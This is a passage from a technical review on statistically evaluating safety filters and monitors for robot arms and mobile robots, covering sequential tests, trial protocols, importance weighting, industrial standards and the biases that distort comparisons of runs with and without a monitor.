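Suppose α is 5%, *N* is 50, and a run counts as a success if it has no contact. The budget then grows by 0.1 percentage points per pair. If both systems avoid contact half the time, the filter leads 3–0 after three pairs with probability 1/64, or 1.6%, which exceeds the 0.3% available. It leads 4–0 after four pairs with probability 1/256, or 0.39%, which is just under the 0.4% available by then. STEP can also stop at random in borderline cases, so its exact stopping points differ slightly.

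Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded results from physical robots. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and another in 92%. With a maximum of 50 runs per policy, STEP needed 19 runs of each to tell them apart. Raising the maximum to 500 increased this to 23, so a higher limit adds few runs when the difference is large. In a task where the robot put a carrot on a plate, STEP could not distinguish success rates of 59% and 68% even after 100 runs of each policy.

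STEP requires a binary outcome and starting conditions drawn independently from the same distribution. If the lighting changes halfway through, or the person moving the hazard becomes more careful after an accident, the guarantee no longer holds. The towel trial used five starting layouts, each repeated ten times, so its result provides little evidence about other layouts.

A binary outcome also treats a light touch and a smashed glass alike. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to any score between 0 and 1. A safety study could give 1 for no contact, 0.5 for a touch that moves nothing and 0 for a knocked-over object. Their test, N-SCORE, uses the same betting idea as Cao and colleagues' monitor. The stake *X* starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

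new *X* = *X* × (1 + ξ × (new system's score − old system's score))

The bet ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. With a 5% limit on false claims, the researchers can declare the new system better when *X* reaches 20. If ξ is 0.5, *X* reaches 20 after eight pairs when the new system scores a full point higher every time, and after 14 pairs when it scores half a point higher every time.

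Snyder and colleagues report that N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests based on binary success. N-SCORE compares average scores, so the scoring scale determines how many light touches count as much as one broken glass. Researchers have to set the scale before the trial, because otherwise they could choose one that favours their filter.

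### A protocol for physical comparisons

No statistical test can correct for a difference in how the two systems were treated. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all 8 runs from the same starting layouts (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.002). If the researchers had switched on a filter at the same time, they would probably have blamed it for the failures.

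The protocol they recommend has four main parts, each of which applies directly to a trial of a monitor:

- **Matched starting conditions.** The researchers mark object positions on the table or overlay a reference photograph on the live camera image. In the shirt task, two policies always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from another, so an uneven mix of layouts could have reversed their ranking.
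- **Interleaved order.** They alternate between systems within one session, so that changes in lighting or wear affect both. A coin toss for the order within each pair prevents one system from always going second.
- **A blind evaluator.** The person who scores the runs does not know which system is active. That person should also not have recorded the demonstrations, because demonstrators learn how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.
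- **Written criteria.** Someone other than the evaluator defines success and each unsafe event in advance. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two of them called it a failure and one a success.

Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed this protocol on a large scale in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, comparing several ways of fine-tuning policies in 1,250 runs on a two-armed robot. For each starting layout, they ran every version in random order before changing the scene, and the operator did not know which version was running. They analysed binary outcomes with STEP and tightened the significance threshold to allow for multiple comparisons. A study of four filter settings, for example, would compare six pairs, each at a threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

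Blinding is harder in a trial of a safety filter because observers can tell that the filter is on when the arm stops short of a bottle or swings wide around it. Objective measurements limit the resulting bias. A sensor under the bottle can record whether it moved, and the written criteria can state how far it must move to count as unsafe. It would also be better to move the hazard with a motorised rail than by hand, since a person who knows that the filter is off may move more cautiously. Agarwal describes neither blinding nor a random order, so the physical counts could include some of this bias.

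### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most ordinary episodes contain no hazard, so they add little to a safety trial. Importance sampling is a way to test risky situations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use it mainly to choose training situations for robots, but the mathematics is the same for testing. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of situation *s* in normal use and *q*(*s*) its probability in the trial. Each outcome then receives the weight

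*w*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

and the weighted average over the trial estimates the rate in normal use.

Suppose a glass stands near the arm's path in 2% of household tasks, and a trial of 400 episodes includes one in half of them. Each episode with a glass has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 20 of the 200 episodes with a glass are unsafe and none of the others are, the estimated household rate is 20 × 0.04 / 400, or 0.2%. A single unsafe event in an episode without a glass would raise the estimate to 0.69%, because its weight is more than twice the combined weight of the other 20.

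Large weights are the main practical danger. They grow quickly when a trial changes the probabilities at every control step, because the ratios from each step multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000.

The method also requires that every situation in normal use has some chance of appearing in the trial. He and colleagues ensure this for their list of candidate situations by choosing some of them at random, but weighting cannot correct for situations missing from the list. A household trial has another problem, because somebody has to know *P*(*s*). For example, if a glass actually stands near the arm in 10% of tasks, the estimate of 0.2% should be 1%.

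### Safety functions on industrial robots

Factory robots already have safety functions that do not depend on the policy. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A protective stop can respond to external sensors, such as a light curtain, as well as to the joint torques and speeds described earlier.

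Speed-and-separation monitoring keeps a moving robot away from people. The required distance includes how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot stops, plus allowances for measurement error. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly. The person covers 0.64 metres before the arm stops, and the arm covers about 0.13, so the robot has to begin stopping when they are at least 0.77 metres apart, before adding the allowances for error.

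Power and force limiting allows gentle contact. The second mode of Römer and colleagues' filter applies this approach by limiting kinetic energy. In their handover task, the limit was 0.265 joules for a hand that could move away and 0.014 joules for one that the robot could trap. For an impact near the eye, it was 0.001 joules. If the moving parts behaved like a 3 kg mass, they would reach these limits at about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm/s.

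All these functions protect people from the robot's motion, and none of them detects a spill. An arm that pours acid beside a beaker instead of into it may be moving slowly, with nobody nearby and no unusual force on its joints. A protective stop could make the spill worse by freezing the arm with the bottle still tilted. A low number of protective stops is therefore weak evidence that the robot handled objects safely.

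Ratings of robot systems can have a similar gap. A 2020 runtime-verification study added safety monitors to the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC), a simulated contest for factory robots. The competition score did not count unsafe proximity, so a system could rank well while breaking the safety rule the monitors checked.

### What workplace records leave out

Public records of learned manipulation at work mostly concern individual disputes or accidents. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The company rejected his allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if proven, the allegations would establish what a robot could do, but not how often robots injure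 people.

US employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the workplace safety regulator, but these reports do not include the number of hours that similar robots worked without an accident. Employers also do not have to state whether a learned policy or a fixed program was controlling the robot.

Operators do not publish counts of unsafe events together with the hours of operation in which they occurred. As a result, nobody outside these companies can calculate any of the following for learned manipulation in workplaces:

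- injuries per robot-hour
- protective stops per robot-hour
- human interventions per robot-hour
- spills or broken objects per robot-hour

Ten reported injuries could mean one per thousand hours or one per million, depending on how long the robots operated. A report of no injuries is equally hard to interpret without the operating hours. By the same calculation as for episodes, *T* hours without an injury give an upper bound of about 3/*T* per hour on the injury rate. To show that a robot causes fewer than one injury per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year, an operator would need about 600,000 injury-free hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, could reach that total in one year, but the bound would be valid only if the operator recorded every injury.

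## What can mislead a comparison of runs with and without a monitor

Even a large trial with a random order and a blind evaluator can give a misleading estimate of a monitor's effect. A monitor that intervenes also changes how long episodes last, which episodes succeed and how much computing time the policy gets, and each of these can shift the measured rate of unsafe events. Some of the resulting errors make the monitor look more effective than it is, and others hide a real benefit.

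### Episodes of unequal length

A monitor that stops episodes early can lower the share of unsafe episodes without making the robot safer at any step. Suppose a policy causes an average of one unsafe event per 1,000 control steps, whatever it is doing. The chance of at least one event in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 39% for a 500-step episode and 22% for a 250-step one. A monitor that stopped every 500-step episode halfway, regardless of risk, would therefore lower the share of unsafe episodes by 44%.

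The rate per step corrects this error but does not account for the unfinished task. Suppose instead that the monitor stops a random half of all attempts at step 250, and the other half complete the task at step 500. If the robot retries until it succeeds, each completed task takes an average of one stopped attempt and one full attempt, or 750 steps.

| Measure | No monitor | Random stops |
|---|---|---|
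| Episodes with an unsafe event | 39% | 31% |
| Unsafe events per 1,000 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe events per completed task | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same monitor can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on how the unsafe-event rate is calculated. The rate per step measures how safely the robot moves, while the rate per completed task also includes the extra exposure from retries. A study should report both rates and the average episode length.

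Interventions can also make episodes longer. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested a collision guard on simulated robots that drive through buildings following written directions. The guard blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows an obstacle too close, or if the same step has already failed, and then turns the robot away. One policy, OmniNav, tended to give up early when it made no progress. With the guard, its average episode grew from 62.9 to 86.2 steps. The number of steps in collision fell by 62% per episode but by about 72% as a share of all steps, so the per-episode figure understates the benefit.

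With the guard on, separate collisions rose from 3.36 to 6.27 per episode. Longer episodes explain only part of this, since the rate per 100 steps also rose from 5.3 to 7.3. The guard also raises the count by breaking one long push against a wall into several short contacts. Pham and colleagues found that merging contacts within 12 steps of each other brought the guarded count below the unguarded one, but a fair comparison has to apply the same merging to the unguarded runs.

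### Contacts after a stop

A robot can still be involved in an unsafe event after a monitor stops it. In a simulation reported in *TASC* (2026), a mobile robot stopped whenever it was due to collide with a pedestrian within two seconds. With ten pedestrians around it, this rule raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot. The size of the effect depends on how readily the simulated pedestrians step aside. Similarly, if a robot arm freezes while holding a dish above the counter, a person can bump into it or the dish can slip.

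A study misses unsafe events caused by a monitor's stops if it ends the episode at the stop, or if its judge works only while the robot is moving. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a navigation study, the simulator registered a collision only when something blocked a move that the robot had attempted, so it never counted people walking into a stationary robot. *EvoPlan* reports that its safety shield removed at least 82% of the contacts that a stop would have prevented, but its judge could not detect any contacts that the stops caused. A study can include these by scoring for a fixed time after each stop, or until someone has cleared the scene, with a judge that also works when the robot is still.

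### How the simulator treats a collision

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated arm could reach its goal by moving through a pillar. The success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes. In such a simulator, a filter that sends the arm around the pillar seems to lower the success rate, because the unfiltered policy's successes include episodes in which a real pillar would have blocked the arm.

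Pham and colleagues' simulator has a setting that either lets a robot slide along a wall it has hit or blocks its forward motion. Without the guard, switching from sliding to blocking lowered success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points across six policies. The guard hardly changed success with sliding (−0.8 to +0.7 points) but raised it by 6.9 to 29.3 points with blocking. Anyone who reports a monitor's effect on task success should therefore state which setting they used and preferably test both.

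Simulated objects also have a detailed shape that appears on screen and a simpler one for calculating contacts. In MuJoCo, the simulator behind SafeLIBERO, the simpler shape can extend beyond the visible one, so the simulator can record a contact before the visible shapes touch. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded contacts in which the visible shapes never met and the obstacle did not move. This left 89% of the collisions recorded without their filter but only 41% of those recorded with it.

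A filtered arm often passes close to an obstacle without touching it, which probably explains why more of its recorded contacts are false. Counting every recorded contact would therefore make the filter look worse than it is. If the two shares apply to episodes, the filter lowered collisions by about 75% counting all recorded contacts and by 89% counting only verified ones. False contacts can also cause real ones, because the simulator pushes back when the arm touches the invisible part of an object's collision shape, which can knock the arm into the object.

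Wilkinson and colleagues developed both the filter and the rule for rejecting contacts, so it is important to check the results with a different rule. When they repeated the analysis with the 1 mm displacement test, every statistically clear difference between the methods remained.

### Episodes that leave the count

Suppose a filter starts in 80% of episodes, and the robot collides in 10% of those. In the other 20%, the detector misses the hazard, so the filter never starts, and the robot collides in 60% of them. The true collision rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, but excluding the episodes in which the filter didn't start gives 10%. The excluded episodes are likely to be difficult ones, since clutter or poor light that causes the detector to miss a hazard can also cause errors in the policy. Researchers can avoid this bias by counting every episode in the group they assigned it to,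 whether or not the filter worked, as Agarwal did.

A rate calculated only over successful episodes also leaves episodes out, though less visibly. In Pham and colleagues' runs without the guard, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes included a collision when robots could slide, compared with 17.6% to 48.4% with blocking. The share fell for five of the six policies, even though the share of steps in collision rose from 4.0–8.0% to 13.9–62.4%.

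Robots that touched a wall now tended to get stuck and fail, so their episodes dropped out of the calculation. The robots had not become better at avoiding walls. Of the episodes that succeeded with a collision under sliding, 44% to 91% failed under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of those that succeeded without a collision. A monitor that stops risky episodes similarly changes which episodes succeed. The safe-success rate avoids this problem because it divides by all episodes.

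### Delay and computing power

A monitor often shares a computer with the policy, so it can slow the policy down or force developers to use a version of the policy that needs less computation. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects success in simulated tasks with moving targets. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds per policy call lowered the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

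Part of the loss comes from pauses, which disrupt tasks that need continuous motion. The rest comes from out-of-date images. If the robot executes *H* commands per policy call and waits *L* steps for each call, the average command relies on an image that is

(*H* − 1)/2 + *L*

steps old. With five commands of 50 milliseconds each and no delay, that is two steps, in which the target moves 1 cm. A delay of 100 milliseconds raises it to four steps and 2 cm, which matters a great deal when the robot has to put a bowl on a small plate.

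A simulator that pauses while the policy computes hides the effect of computation delay. If the objects are stationary, even a realistic delay mostly just makes the task take longer. *Reflex* (2026) describes how to account for the delay by measuring it on real hardware, converting it into simulated time, and keeping the simulated robot idle for that long while the rest of the scene keeps moving.

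A study should report both a monitor's computing time and the delay it adds, because the two can differ. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) computes for about 27 milliseconds at each step but adds only 0.008 milliseconds of waiting, because it runs while the robot is moving. Its result still describes the scene as it was about 27 milliseconds earlier, and an arm moving at 0.2 m/s covers about 5 mm in that time.

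Developers may speed up a policy to make room for a filter. In Agarwal's work, removing unused inputs and halving the number of refinement steps behind each action chunk shortened policy calls from 343 to 177 milliseconds. In tests where the hazard moved 300 mm, the faster version lowered task success by 4.17 percentage points with the filter on but caused no significant change without it, so a developer who tested it only without the filter would have missed the loss.

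One possible reason is that the filter pushes the arm into unfamiliar positions, where a less precise policy recovers less well. The result does not prove this, because a change can be significant in one comparison and not in another by chance. Proving it would require a direct test of whether the two changes differ. The collision rates that Agarwal reports for the six hazard motions come from the slower version, so they should not be quoted with the 177-millisecond timing as if both described one system.

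### Unequal baselines

Filters from different research groups usually differ in more than one respect. Agarwal compared a filter on hand commands with OSCBF, which filters motor torques, but the two also used different models of the robot. OSCBF's protective spheres end short of the open fingertips, while Agarwal's ellipsoids enclose the whole gripper with some margin. Agarwal also left OSCBF at its published settings. Enclosing the hazard in a sphere, as described earlier, closed almost two-thirds of the gap in collision rates when the hazard moved 300 mm. Agarwal therefore does not claim that filtering torques protects less well than filtering hand commands.

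The choice of safety margin can have as large an effect as the choice of method. One of Pham and colleagues' policies succeeded without a collision in 33.6% of episodes when the guard blocked steps ending within 2 cm of an obstacle, and in about 47% when the distance was 10 cm or more. Researchers who test two filters at one setting each could mistake such a difference for a better design. They can avoid this by testing each filter over a range of margins and comparing task success at equal collision rates.

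The unfiltered policy's success rate can also vary between studies. Three studies ran AEGIS with π0.5 on the same 32 SafeLIBERO scenes, and it raised task success by 4.9, 9.7 and 19.0 percentage points. Success with AEGIS on was similar in all three, between 64.9% and 68.1%. Most of the spread comes from the unfiltered policy, which succeeded in 60.0%, 57.8% and 49.1% of episodes. Wilkinson and colleagues found the largest gain, using their modified version of the test. Each study therefore has to run its own unfiltered policy under the same settings as its filters, rather than take a baseline from another paper.

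### Runs that do not repeat

Researchers often start the runs with and without a monitor from the same scene and random seed. These runs match at most until the monitor first intervenes. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that follows a person, with a gate that slows the robot when a small network predicts a collision. When they retested an unchanged policy on the same episodes, its collision rate changed by up to 1.4 percentage points and its success rate by up to 2.7. Researchers who test the baseline one month and the monitor the next could report such a change as an effect of the monitor.

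Lyu and colleagues ran the policy with and without the gate at the same time and added pairs of runs in which both versions were identical. The collision rate fell by 3.77 points with the gate, compared with 0.29 points in the identical pairs. On a different set of episodes, with ambiguous instructions, a gate had seemed to lower collisions by 0.59 points (p = 0.043), but the reduction was only 0.06 points when both versions ran at the same time. They also found that the benchmark's released code carried information over from one episode to the next, and fixing this changed some results by several points.

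### Scenes as samples

Matched episodes with a yes-or-no outcome are usually analysed with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that end differently. As *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) sets out, the change in the success rate is

(*n*₀₁ − *n*₁₀) / *N*

where *n*₀₁ is the number of episodes that fail under the old version and succeed under the new one, *n*₁₀ is the number that do the opposite, and *N* is the number of pairs. In one of Pham and colleagues' comparisons, the guard turned 173 failures into successes and 46 successes into failures over 1,839 episodes, a gain of 6.9 points. If the guard had no effect, each of those 219 changes would be equally likely to go either way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 points, although the number depends on how often the two versions disagree.

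McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs of episodes from the same scene are not. Agarwal's permutation test instead averages the paired differences within each scene and swaps the labels "with" and "without" for whole scenes. Each swap reverses the sign of that scene's average. The p-value is the share of label combinations for which the overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

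Suppose six scenes have 20 pairs of runs each, and the filter lowers the share of unsafe episodes by 40, 30, 25, 20 and 10 percentage points in five scenes and raises it by 5 in the sixth, for an average reduction of 20 points. Swapping the "with filter" and "without filter" labels within scenes gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Four of them have an average at least as far from zero, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. If 30 of the 120 pairs improved and 6 got worse, which is the same 20-point reduction, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.00007. The evidence that the filter helped in these six scenes is strong, but six scenes are too few to establish that it would help in others.

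The same scene can also appear in several conditions, as in Agarwal's experiments with six hazard motions. Agarwal's statistical test therefore swaps the labels for a scene in all its conditions together, so that one awkward scene isn't counted several times.

### Restarting from a saved state

Averages over whole runs do not show what a particular intervention prevented. In a simulator, researchers can save the state just before the intervention and continue from there both with and without it.

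In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used a related method with a simulated car. They recorded runs without a monitor, then replayed them exactly while the monitor logged its alerts. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash. If it could brake at any time, an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard, and the run would not show whether the monitor could handle it. The method therefore leaves out any harm from false alarms, including crashes that unnecessary braking might cause.

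For a manipulation task, the saved state has to include the positions and velocities of all objects, the low-level controller's internal state, the remaining commands in the action chunk and the state of the random number generator. A single 50-millisecond command rarely decides the outcome, so when a filter corrects many steps in a row, it makes more sense to switch the whole stretch of corrections on or off than a single correction.

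Many policies choose their commands partly at random, so each version needs many continuations with different seeds. If the glass falls in 14 of 20 continuations without the corrections and in 3 of 20 with them, the corrections lowered the risk from about 70% to 15%. If it falls in 1 of 20 either way, they were probably unnecessary. Researchers should choose the restart points at random from all interventions, including those in runs that ended well, because choosing only dramatic rescues would exaggerate the benefit.

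### Thresholds and scenarios chosen from the results

A developer who tries several thresholds on the test episodes and reports the best one will overstate the monitor's performance. Suppose ten thresholds are equally good, and each measured result has an independent random error of about 2 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will then look about 3 points better than it is.

Pham and colleagues set their guard's distance at 5 cm before the evaluation. They later found that 47.0% of episodes succeeded without a collision at 10 cm, compared with 39.2% at 5 cm, but they kept the original setting for their main results. Lyu and colleagues checked their gate on 281 episodes that were not used to train its network. Collisions fell by 4.13 points, about the same as on the full set, but the gain in success fell from 2.03 to 0.07 points. The 95% interval for the held-out gain, −2.35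 to +2.56, includes the original gain, so the held-out episodes neither confirm nor refute it. If an arm will work in new kitchens, developers should hold out whole scenes, because new episodes from a familiar scene are too similar to the ones used for tuning.

Choosing scenarios because the policy failed in them can make even a useless monitor appear to help, because some of those failures were partly bad luck and a second run would have gone better anyway. Lyu and colleagues did not select episodes this way, but their data show the effect. In one pair of runs, their original policy collided in 149 of 1,380 episodes, and a retrained version collided in 200. The retrained version collided in only 101 of the 149 episodes in which the original had collided. Judged by those 149 episodes alone, retraining would appear to have cut collisions by a third, although it raised them by a third across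 all 1,380. Choosing scenarios from one set of runs and then running both versions afresh avoids this error.

A reasonable choice of tasks can still limit how far the results generalize. Wen and colleagues chose four tasks that are sensitive to the target's motion and that policies complete almost perfectly when the target is stationary. This makes the effect of delay easy to measure, but the drop from 71.5% to 40.5% is not an estimate for household tasks in general.

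### Coverage depends on the policy

A monitor's coverage is the share of hazardous situations that it detects and resolves before harm occurs. The rate of unsafe events that remains is

hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

Suppose a policy creates a hazard in 10% of episodes and the monitor prevents harm in 90% of these, so 1% of all episodes end in harm. Further training then lowers the hazard rate to 2%, mostly by removing the hazards that the monitor handled well, and the monitor now prevents harm in only 50% of hazardous episodes. The harm rate is still 1%. Anyone who assumed that the monitor would still prevent harm in 90% of hazardous episodes would have predicted 0.2%.

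Terrosi and colleagues observed this effect in their simulated car. They paired the same monitor with five versions of a driving policy from successive stages of training. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
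| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The later version drove better without the monitor, but with the monitor it crashed more often than the earlier version at every traffic level. Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence of how common it is. All their versions drove very badly by real-world standards.

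The same could happen to a robot arm. If training removes most collisions with the gripper but few with the forearm, a filter that guards only the gripper covers a smaller share of the remaining hazards. Pham and colleagues' guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps, depending on the policy. Coverage also depends on perception. Lyu and colleagues' gate lowered collisions by about 4 points when the simulator supplied people's positions and identities, but by only about 1 point when a learned detector did. Developers therefore need to test the policy, monitor and sensors together after every update.

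Operators may also pay less attention when a monitor is running. Suppose an operator watching a robot without a monitor catches 60 of every 100 hazards, so 40 cause harm. A monitor that catches 80 would leave 20, and an equally attentive operator would miss 8 of those. If the operator relies on the monitor and catches only a fifth of the remaining 20, 16 cause harm. That is fewer than the 40 without a monitor, but twice the 8 the developer expected. These numbers are hypothetical, because the manipulation trials described above measured contacts and completed tasks, not the operator's attention. A trial could measure attention by staging the same occasional hazards with and without the monitor and logging every human intervention.

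### A trial with three groups

Researchers can separate several of these effects by dividing episodes at random into three groups, which a clinical trial would call arms. All three use the same scenes, time limits and judge, in interleaved order:

- **No monitor.** The policy runs in the configuration that developers would choose if they had no monitor.
- **Shadow mode.** The monitor runs on the robot's computer but cannot intervene, and the policy uses any cheaper configuration that the monitor requires.
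- **Active monitor.** The setup is the same as in shadow mode, except that the monitor can intervene.

Suppose the shares of unsafe episodes are 40%, 43% and 20% in these groups, and the success rates are 70%, 64% and 60%.

| Difference | What it isolates | Unsafe episodes | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode minus no monitor | Delay, shared computing power and any cheaper configuration | +3 points | −6 points |
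| Active monitor minus shadow mode | The interventions | −23 points | −4 points |
| Active monitor minus no monitor | The total effect for the user | −20 points | −10 points |

In this example, 6 of the 10 points of lost success come from the computing load, which a faster processor might remove. A trial without the shadow group would show only the total loss of 10 points, and readers would probably blame it on overcautious interventions.

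The shadow group also lets the judge measure the monitor's errors directly. The robot carries on after each alarm, so the judge can see whether an unsafe event followed and whether any event occurred without an alarm. The judge cannot tell from these runs whether an intervention would have worked.

The separation is imperfect when the two causes interact. If a policy that uses less compute loses successes only while the filter is correcting it, as Agarwal's results suggest, the loss appears in the difference between the active and shadow groups and looks like an effect of the interventions alone. Extra simulated runs with the active filter and the full policy would reveal the interaction. Three groups also need more episodes than two, although sequential tests such as those of Snyder and colleagues can limit the number run on a physical robot.

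If the budget allows a fourth group, it can test whether the timing of the monitor's interventions matters. Lyu and colleagues applied their gate's slowdowns at random moments, about as often as the gate did. The robot collided in 13.67% of episodes, compared with 13.78% without the gate and 9.83% with the real gate. When they slowed the robot strongly at every step, collisions fell to 6.01%, but the robot succeeded in only 6.54% of episodes.
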